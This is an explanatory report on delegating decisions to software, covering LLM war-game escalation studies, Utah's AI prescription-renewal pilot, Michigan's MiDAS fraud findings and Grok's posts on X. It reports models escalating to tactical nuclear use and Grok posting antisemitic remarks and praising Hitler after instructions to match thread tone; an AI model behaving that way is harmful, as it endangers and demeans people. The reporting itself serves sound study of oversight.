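Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions. In late February 2026 it moved to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which shut the company out of military work, and the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. Within hours, according to Anthropic's lawsuit, the military reportedly used Anthropic's tools in an attack on Iran.

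Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's AI systems were not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon maintained that it must be free to use the software it buys for any lawful purpose. This position has some merit, because elected governments are accountable for how they fight wars and software companies are not. But a company that knows its product's weaknesses has good reason not to sell it for a use in which those weaknesses could kill people.

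In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This resembles Park's concern that part of the real authority over a decision stays with the software's vendor. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

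Neither of Anthropic's conditions would have prevented Claude's use in Maven, where it helps the people who approve strikes. The dispute was about who may hand over the decision to fire and did not address how carefully a human must check the information before deciding.

### War games with language models in charge

Researchers have used war games to test what might happen if language models decided when to escalate a conflict. The first well-known experiment was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues. Eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 turns. On each turn, they chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran the game with five models and three starting situations: a calm one, an invasion and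 a cyberattack.

They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the games. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and behave safely, which is some evidence that such training helps. All five models are now obsolete.

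Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing, though some reduced the level of violence. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying.

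These results are little evidence of how often a model would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Nobody dies in a game, and a model may treat the scenario as fiction, in which crises usually get worse. Payne's games also began in a nuclear crisis and offered nuclear weapons as ordinary moves, so a high rate of use is less surprising than it sounds. His study did not compare the models with human players under the same rules. An earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024) by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and their choices depended more on details of the scenario.

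Payne found that GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. The argument for letting software decide is strongest when there is no time to ask a person, so tests without time pressure could make a model look much safer than it would be in the situations where a military most wants to use it.

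## Prescription renewals in Utah: a planned transfer from adviser to decider

In the American campaign against Iran, a person had to approve every strike. Utah plans to stop requiring a person's approval before a prescription is renewed. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which software from Doctronic judges whether patients with chronic conditions can have more of a drug they already take. At first a physician must approve each renewal. If the results are good enough, physicians will review renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually they will review only a small share.

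People often hand authority to software without planning to, as when programmers gradually let their agent run more commands without approval. Utah wrote the stages of the transfer into a contract, so one can judge whether the evidence from each stage justifies the next.

### What Doctronic can renew

A patient confirms her identity on a website and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software compares this with a national prescription database. A chatbot then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the software renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the information conflicts, the case goes to one of Doctronic's physicians. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

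The software may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people abuse them. The about 190 drugs it may renew include treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, but Utah's AI office can suspend such rules for a company during a trial. Renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

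### The three phases

The stages come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title includes the word "draft", the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
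| Two | The next 1,000 | Review every decision afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | Review 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic's software advises in Phase One and decides from Phase Two on. In Phase Two a physician still reviews every case, but the patient may already have the pills by then. A physician who spots a mistake the next day can usually still phone the patient before much harm is done.

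Press reports disagree about how the first 250 cases are counted. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class before the software could act alone in that class. The agreement instead counts 250 patients across the whole pilot. Its drug list uses at least nine classes, so a count by class would mean at least 2,250 decisions with prior review, including 250 for blood thinners and similar drugs. Under the actual rule, Phase One could end after including very few patients on blood thinners.

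The sources also disagree on a smaller point, the share of cases reviewed in Phase Two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts it at 10%, whereas the agreement requires review of every case. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed, but a letter the state sent in April still described clinician review soon after each prescription.

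The state requires evidence of consistent safety, as well as 250 patients, before Phase One can end. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One seven months after its launch, although the company had told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement runs for 12 months from October 2025 and allows one extension of up to 12 more, so the pilot needed an extension to continue past late October 2026.

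### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work. Physicians' agreement with the recommended renewals has been reported as both 91% and 97%, depending on how agreement was measured. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the first reviewing physician agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as a lab result, in the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed those cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

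For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| Software's output | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second would renew | 43 |
| Renew | Neither would renew on that information | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

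The 91% figure is the better measure of agreement. The second physician apparently reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 easy approvals, they would probably have objected to some.

Neither figure measures how often the software was right. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the physician saw nothing on her screen to suggest one. Utah's AI office has started an independent review, which should help. It could also have testers pose as patients on blood thinners who mention black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, and count how many of those renewals are approved.

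### What 250 patients can reveal

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the cases in which its software and physicians disagreed, and gave none a rating above "minor-to-moderate" risk. These results are encouraging, but a small pilot provides little evidence about rare harms.

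Suppose a renewal seriously harms a patient with probability p. The chance that n patients in a row all escape harm is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 250 patients, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. So if none of the 250 patients comes to serious harm, we can rule out a rate above 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not a lower one. In general, the upper bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

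| Patients without a serious harm | Upper bound on the rate of harm | Patients harmed per 100,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (end of Phase One) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (end of Phase Two) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Few people would accept serious harm to 1,200 patients in 100,000 for the sake of convenient refills. The true rate is probably far lower, but concluding that requires evidence beyond the 250 patients, such as the fact that most of the drugs are fairly safe.

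For particular drugs the bound is much weaker. If ten of the 250 patients take a blood thinner and none of them comes to harm, the upper bound for that group is about 26%. (The shortcut would give 30%, since it is only rough for small numbers.)

The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice the harm. A patient may start bleeding six weeks after the renewal and go to a hospital where nobody knows that Doctronic was involved. And in Phase One a physician reviews renewals before they reach the pharmacy, so the absence of injuries is evidence about the software and the physician together. The number of dangerous renewals that physicians blocked would be a better guide to what the software would do alone.

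Two hundred and fifty patients are enough to find a common fault, since a mistake that affects one patient in twenty would almost certainly turn up. Sampling in Phase Three could find rarer faults over time. Suppose the software renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are dangerous. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one dangerous renewal in a given month, and about a 95% chance over six months. If the reviewers recognise it, Doctronic can fix the cause. But sampling gives individual patients almost no protection, because physicians never see 19 of every 20 dangerous renewals. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to the staged design on similar grounds, because human review becomes occasional instead of continuous.

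### The licensing board's request

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may spend months or years on the wrong treatment. Its chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds after six months that a patient's condition has changed, he told the Associated Press reporter Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

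The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. It also said that medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. The board only advises the department, so it could not overrule the refusal. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

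The state's answer was correct about Phase One, but the board was mainly worried about later phases. A physician's approvals can show whether the software would be safe without her only by revealing which renewals she would have stopped. The state's stronger argument was that it would not move to the next phase until the data supported it, though neither its letter nor the agreement gives a threshold for how often physicians must concur with the software or how few serious errors it must make.

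The objections changed the pilot. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and by July the state had taken a drug of that kind off the list. The office also proposed that patients on three blood-thinning drugs answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician at about 90 days and have current lab results on file. The proposed lab requirement seems inconsistent with the memo's description of the list as already excluding drugs that need routine lab monitoring. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

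Responsibility is also unsettled. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The agreement also protects physicians whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber, provided they rely on the software and don't deal with the patient. No one could tell from a physician's name on such a prescription who had decided to renew it, as with the acting chairman's name on the cancelled humanities grants.

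### The case for removing the physician

According to the AI office's memo, a covering clinician commonly works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent lab results or changes in the patient's health, though the office concedes that precise national data are lacking. If that is the usual practice, a chatbot that asks every patient about side effects and interactions may check more thoroughly than the physician it replaces. Utah's AI director, Zach Boyd, told Perrone that the software had so far been too cautious, often referring uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

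Physicians are also scarce. By Doctronic's account, at least part of every Utah county but five has a shortage of primary care doctors. The memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and notes that new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. An automatic renewal takes minutes. If a physician has to approve every renewal, the software saves some work, but the number of patients it can serve still depends on how many physicians are available.

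Doctronic's founders argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. They cite 125,000 American deaths a year among people who don't take their medication as prescribed. That figure overstates what faster renewals could achieve. One founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, and he includes people who cannot afford the drug. Faster renewals won't help them or people who forget their pills. Faster renewals might still prevent some of the remaining deaths, and even a small share of 125,000 would be many people.

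### AI against physicians

The broader argument for letting software decide is that AI now outperforms physicians in many tests. Microsoft AI reported one of the largest gaps so far in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The system also chose tests with a lower estimated cost (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026).

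AI has also outscored physicians who had the same AI to help them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 physicians. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely more than the 74% of those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This fits the wider finding that adding a person tends to make results worse when the AI is the more accurate of the two.

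These results are strong evidence that AI can reason well from clinical facts, but weaker evidence about renewals, mainly because someone else had already collected the facts. In a 2025 version of Microsoft's test, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a language model had the case file, answered questions from the doctor or system being tested, and made up plausible results for tests that were not in the file. Real patients forget which pills they take and leave out symptoms that seem unrelated. The question in a renewal is usually whether something has changed since the last visit, and a system can reason perfectly from what the patient typed and still miss the change. The AI office acknowledges that records over time matter most in chronic disease, the area the pilot covers, but it recommended only encouraging patients to share their records because a strict requirement would shut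 out many people who have no regular doctor.

Doctronic's own study covered 500 real urgent-care telehealth visits. Its software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the software's in 36.1% of cases. The company's founders co-wrote the study, no outside scientists had reviewed it, and it tested diagnosis, not renewals. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello (2026) also considered the earlier evidence limited.

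Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested AI as an adviser in a study of 39,849 visits to ordinary clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it, though their patients did not clearly report feeling better afterwards. So AI can improve care outside simulations, but the clinicians in this study still made the decisions.

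### Delayed treatment and wrong renewals

Even an accurate reviewer does patients some harm when she delays renewals that turn out to be fine. Utah's figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. If the second physician was right whenever the two disagreed, then for every 1,000 requests, prior review stopped 22 renewals that should not have gone ahead on the information available and delayed 43 that should have. If the first physician also missed nothing, review does more good than harm only if a wrong renewal is more than about twice as bad as a delayed one.

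A short delay would probably do many patients no harm. Someone with two weeks of pills left, for example, can wait for a lab result. Utah's pharmacists can also already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The AI office rightly cites this rule as a precedent for renewing on limited information, but the rule also reduces the number of patients who would go without their medicine if a physician still had to approve each renewal. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

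Mello notes that physicians also use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring a patient in, and may then find an unrelated problem or offer preventive care. Comparing correct and incorrect renewals would not measure the loss of that visit. Patients without a doctor would not be giving up such a visit, so they could benefit more from automatic renewal than patients who see a doctor regularly.

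The balance also varies by drug. Missing an allergy pill for a week is unpleasant, and renewing one wrongly is rarely dangerous, so there is little reason to keep a physician in that decision. With a blood thinner, a gap in treatment can cause a stroke, and a wrong renewal can cause a fatal bleed. Utah's safeguards now treat blood thinners more strictly, but the agreement still moves all drugs to the next phase together. The rule that Medical Economics described, with 250 reviewed decisions in each drug class, would have been better.

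## Michigan's automated fraud findings: replacing the caseworker

Utah's agreement requires Doctronic's software to work under a physician before it renews any prescription by itself, but Michigan's unemployment agency let its software penalize people from the day it went live. From October 2013 to August 2015, a program called MiDAS could accuse people of benefit fraud, find them guilty, fine them and take their tax refunds without a caseworker looking at the file. The state later reversed 85% of the fraud findings that it classified as made by the computer alone.

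MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) followed if-then rules that people had written and learned nothing from data, so it was not AI in today's sense. It is relevant here because, like an AI agent, it had the authority to carry out a whole series of actions, from opening a case to collecting the money, and each took effect unless somebody stopped it. An AI agent with the same authority might judge claimants better, but they would be just as exposed to its mistakes.

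### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

Under Michigan law, a claimant commits fraud only if she intentionally misrepresents something important and is overpaid as a result. Federal judge David Lawson's opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) gives the fullest account of how MiDAS concluded that claimants had committed fraud.

MiDAS began by comparing the wages employers reported for each quarter with the benefits people received in that quarter. Someone who works for five weeks and then loses her job will legitimately appear in both sets of records. To tell whether she had earned wages and claimed benefits in the same week, the agency asked employers for weekly figures. When an employer didn't supply them, MiDAS divided the quarter's pay equally among its 13 weeks, a method called *income spreading*. If she had earned $6,500 in her five weeks, she would appear to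 have earned $500 in every week of the quarter, including the eight when she had no job.

MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire. It asked whether she had intentionally provided false information, and why she believed she was entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. If she chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or reported for her, the program found intentional fraud even if she had answered no to the first question.

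The program also found intentional fraud if a claimant did not reply to its questionnaire within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Many people did not know they had to reply. The program reviewed claims up to six years old, so it sent questionnaires to people who had stopped checking their agency accounts long before. The emails telling them to log in did not mention fraud, and the program kept posting letters to addresses even after earlier ones had been returned.

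If the overpayment was $500 or more, the penalty was four times that amount, plus interest of 1% a month. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. If she did not pay, the agency took her tax refunds and then part of her wages. An employee could carry out any of these steps except generating the questionnaire, but MiDAS did not need an employee for any of them.

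Most of this happened because the program was applying the agency's own rules, though there seems to have been a coding error as well. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, of a major fault in importing data into the $47 million system. As a result, the system often accused people on incomplete information. But even with perfect data, the rules would have treated mismatched records and unanswered messages as fraud.

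### Two honest claimants

Grant Bauserman lost his job at a Michigan manufacturer in September 2013 and drew unemployment benefits of $362 a week until March 2014. On 31 March, after his benefits had ended, his old employer paid him a bonus for his work in 2013. He had no earnings to report for the weeks he claimed benefits.

The bonus fell in the first quarter of 2014. The agency's notices, reproduced in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Appellant's Appendix, Volume One* (2021), treat it as weekly pay:

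- $36,963 spread over 13 weeks made about $2,843 a week, far too much for him to qualify for benefits.
- He had received $362 in 11 of those weeks, so the agency said it had overpaid him 11 × $362 = $3,982.
- The fourfold penalty was 4 × $3,982 = $15,928.
- He therefore owed $19,910, before interest.

The agency had posted a request for information to his online account in October 2014, seven months after he stopped claiming. He found it in late November and wrote back on 1 December that he had earned nothing from the company in 2014. Two days later the agency issued notices saying he had been ineligible and had intentionally misled it. He sent a letter from his former employer in January and the pay slip for the bonus in March. In June 2015 the state took his tax refund anyway. He sued on 9 September, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void". The notices do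 not show whether an employee was involved, but anyone who read the pay slip would have seen that the accusation was wrong.

Theresa Martin had a part-time job and had to report her pay every week, but her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment. If she earned $300 one week and $100 the next (invented figures), she would have reported $200 for each. Her employer reported what she had earned each week, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. According to Northern Express' *Unemployed and Under Attack* (2016), she had collected $2,000 in benefits and the state demanded $9,000. She waited a year and a half for a hearing, where a judge dismissed the case almost immediately.

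### What the state's review found

In August 2017 the state published its review of 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate figures for cases the computer resolved and cases it passed to an investigator. The reversal counts below are calculated from its percentages.

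| How the agency originally handled the case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved by the computer program | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Started by the program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review. According to Associated Press (2017), that review covered the first batch of just over 20,000 cases that the computer had handled alone.

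The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't due but had not intended to commit fraud. The fraud findings were still wrong, because the law requires intent and the penalty depended on it. An error rate of 85% is so high that almost any review would have helped. Cancelling half of the 40,195 automated findings at random would have left about 20,000 wrong decisions instead of 34,000, even counting the correct findings that would have been cancelled.

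The error rate was 85% without a person involved and 44% with one, which suggests that people helped. But their involvement may not explain the whole difference, because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, the way the Dane County researchers assigned the risk score. Investigators may have received the cases with more evidence, such as those in which the claimant had replied.

The state's review standard also affected the comparison. According to Lawson, the examiners overturned every finding that rested on a failure to respond, regardless of the facts. If the program made more of those findings than the investigators did, that alone would have made its reversal rate higher.

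It is also unclear which cases belong in which row. The 40,195 computer-resolved cases are 64% of those reviewed, yet Lawson cites the agency's estimate that only about 14.8% of its findings might have been fully automated. The classification depends largely on what counts as a person's involvement. In claimant Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in answers Pak had given two years earlier and opened the files. According to the system's log, an automatic process closed them about four hours later. One employee swore that she had decided his case, and another testified that she saw no sign of automation, which Lawson found remarkable.

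Even employees who made the decision themselves could use the same logic trees as the program. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%, and 72% of those reversals were because it had averaged wages over a quarter. All other reasons together led to reversals in about 13% of the cases reviewed. Wage averaging therefore caused most of the known errors in these cases, and employees who applied the formula themselves or trusted its output could not catch the resulting mistakes.

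### How the errors came to light

MiDAS made automated fraud findings for 22 months. Appeals should have revealed the problem much sooner, but they resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Many people first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund, after the 30 days for appealing had passed. The right to appeal gave them little protection because MiDAS, which made the findings, also failed to deliver the notices.

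The pressure came from people who had seen many cases. In April 2015 a group of claimants sued state officials in federal court. In May, Luke Shaefer, a professor at the University of Michigan, and Steve Gray, who ran a project that helped claimants, warned the US Department of Labor that the new procedures were subjecting many innocent people to fraud charges. In July the state's auditor criticised the handling of undeliverable mail, and in August the agency turned off automated fraud findings. Mark Risk, a lawyer who represented Martin, told Northern Express a year later that he was getting no new fraud cases.

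The Department of Labor told states in October 2015 that they could not find fraud with automated systems "without the input of agency staff". That is a weak requirement, considering how little some of the staff input in Michigan had amounted to. A month later the department reported that Michigan's practices had broken federal law in several ways, including by spreading income and by inferring intent from silence. (Gray later ended up in charge of the agency. Bridge Michigan reports that the governor appointed him in June 2019.)

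### What people got back

The federal lawsuit ended in a settlement in early 2017. Bridge Michigan reports that the settlement required the agency to review each computer-generated finding, to give people proper notice and a chance to respond before collecting money, and to stop spreading income. The state said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. It owed no refund to many of the people whose findings it reversed, because the agency had never collected money from them.

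Refunds did not make up for all the harm done in the meantime. Risk said the false accusations had led to countless bankruptcies and at least one suicide. Whether people could also get damages took much longer to settle. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices held that Bauserman and others could sue the state for money for allegedly taking their property without due process. Bridge Michigan reports that the state made a payment that autumn.

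The federal case against the agency's staff and contractors went less well for claimants. Lawson found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures "failed to satisfy rudimentary due process requirements", but he refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected because their circumstances differed. Some people had received confusing notices, others had received none, and only some had been harmed by income spreading. Each person therefore had to prove her own case, even though the same program had processed them all. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), an appeals court then ruled for two agency supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

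### The pressure to do without reviewers

The agency had understandable reasons to automate. Risk, one of its critics, said the federal government had repeatedly warned Michigan that it was bad at catching fraud. A spokeswoman said the system was meant to free up resources to help people who qualified for benefits. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the agency wanted the software to decide as much of the claims process as possible.

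Automation was meant to do more than save money. CSG, one of the contractors, recommended automation to reverse a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they saw such a finding as too punitive. That reluctance may have let some real fraud go unpunished, but staff who hesitate before imposing a fourfold penalty are also a safeguard, which CSG planned to remove.

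The agency could have kept most of the savings by letting the program flag suspicious cases and having people decide which were fraud. Lawson saw nothing inherently wrong with using spread income to *investigate* an overpayment, since it gives a caseworker a reason to ask for the weekly figures, but he objected to basing a fraud finding on it alone. If a caseworker had needed an hour per case, which is a guess, the roughly 67,700 cases would have occupied about 20 people for the 22 months. That expense is not obviously unaffordable beside a $47 million computer system and the later cost of reviewing the cases again. But the salaries come out of the agency's current budget, while a wrong finding hurts the claimant first.

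Staff cuts make it more tempting to replace caseworkers. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he was talking about AI tasks in general, not about decisions on benefits. Ajay Phogat, an official from the border agency, disagreed and favoured keeping people in the loop.

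Rojas wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges, on networks that the department had analysed and monitored continuously. Those are sensible precautions against an agent that breaks into a system or that an attacker takes over. They would have done little for Bauserman, because MiDAS needed no improper access to take his tax refund, and a network monitor would have shown it working normally.

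## Grok and other AI accounts that publish without an editor

Michigan could refund the money MiDAS wrongly took, but nobody can take back a statement that thousands of people have read. A chatbot is an advisory system when a reporter checks and rewrites its draft, but it is a deciding system when an account automatically posts whatever it writes.

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posts replies on X, Musk's social network, without anyone reading them first. Users tag @grok under a post and ask, for example, "is this real?", and Grok often replies publicly in fewer than 450 characters (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The advantage is speed. A false rumour can spread across a social network within an hour, so a correction that waits for an editor may come too late.

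### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". CBS News traces one series of posts to a screenshot in which Grok claimed to recognise a woman named Cindy Steinberg, who was apparently fictional. Grok accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods and suggested that her surname was typical of people who did such things. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. After users pointed out that it had the wrong person, Grok admitted the mistake several times but kept bringing up Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation.

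xAI apologised three days later. Its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blamed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed software that feeds instructions to the model, and it accidentally brought back a set of old ones. xAI therefore placed the fault outside the model itself. Its engineers ran *ablations*, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which part causes a behaviour, and traced the posts to three instructions. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The last told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

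xAI said the instruction about tone made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread. If those posts were hateful, matching their tone meant writing something hateful too, and the instruction to be engaging made Grok less likely to refuse. Grok's own replies also became part of the thread, so each hateful reply could make the next more likely to be hateful. That may be why it kept returning to Steinberg after admitting its mistake.

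According to this account, a coding error restored the instructions, which gave Grok the unintended objective of holding users' attention by echoing them. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July, when xAI stopped the replies. The company then removed the old code, reworked the surrounding system and published Grok's new *system prompt*, the standing instructions that guide all its answers.

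### Problems with xAI's explanation

Grok's antisemitic posts began before the update. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that on 5 July Grok had posted that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. Axios also quotes Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council as saying that Grok had used its catchphrase about Jewish surnames, "every damn time", hundreds of times and that this was not new.

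He and some reporters blamed a different instruction. The weekend before, xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) says Grok's behaviour appeared to stem from that update. xAI removed the line on the day of the worst posts, which suggests it suspected the line too, but it later blamed three other instructions.

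Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post of 12 July in which Musk blamed the model. He said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had already called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" and said that a fix would probably require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

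Musk's and xAI's explanations could both be right. Ablations can show that Grok would not have written the posts without certain instructions, but that doesn't prove the model was sound, since another model with the same instructions might have refused to praise Hitler.

The July posts were also the third time that year that xAI had blamed a change to Grok's instructions:

| Date (2025) | What Grok did | xAI's explanation |
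|---|---|---|
| February | Ignored sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation | An employee changed the prompt without asking anyone |
| 14 May | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects | An employee made an unauthorised change and got around the review process |
| 7–8 July | Posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler | An update restored old instructions |

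Newsday (2025) reports that in May the computer scientist Jen Golbeck showed Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. xAI then promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* reports that the company also promised a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

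That team would have been a human on the loop, but in July xAI did not act fast enough to prevent much of the harm. The company said it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. If it meant morning in California, Grok kept replying for at least three more hours. Publishing the prompts presumably didn't help either, because the old instructions came in through a separate piece of code. Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), members of Congress from both parties, asked Musk in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* which of the promised checks xAI had put in place and whether its tests had given any warning before the update.

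### What an editor would have caught

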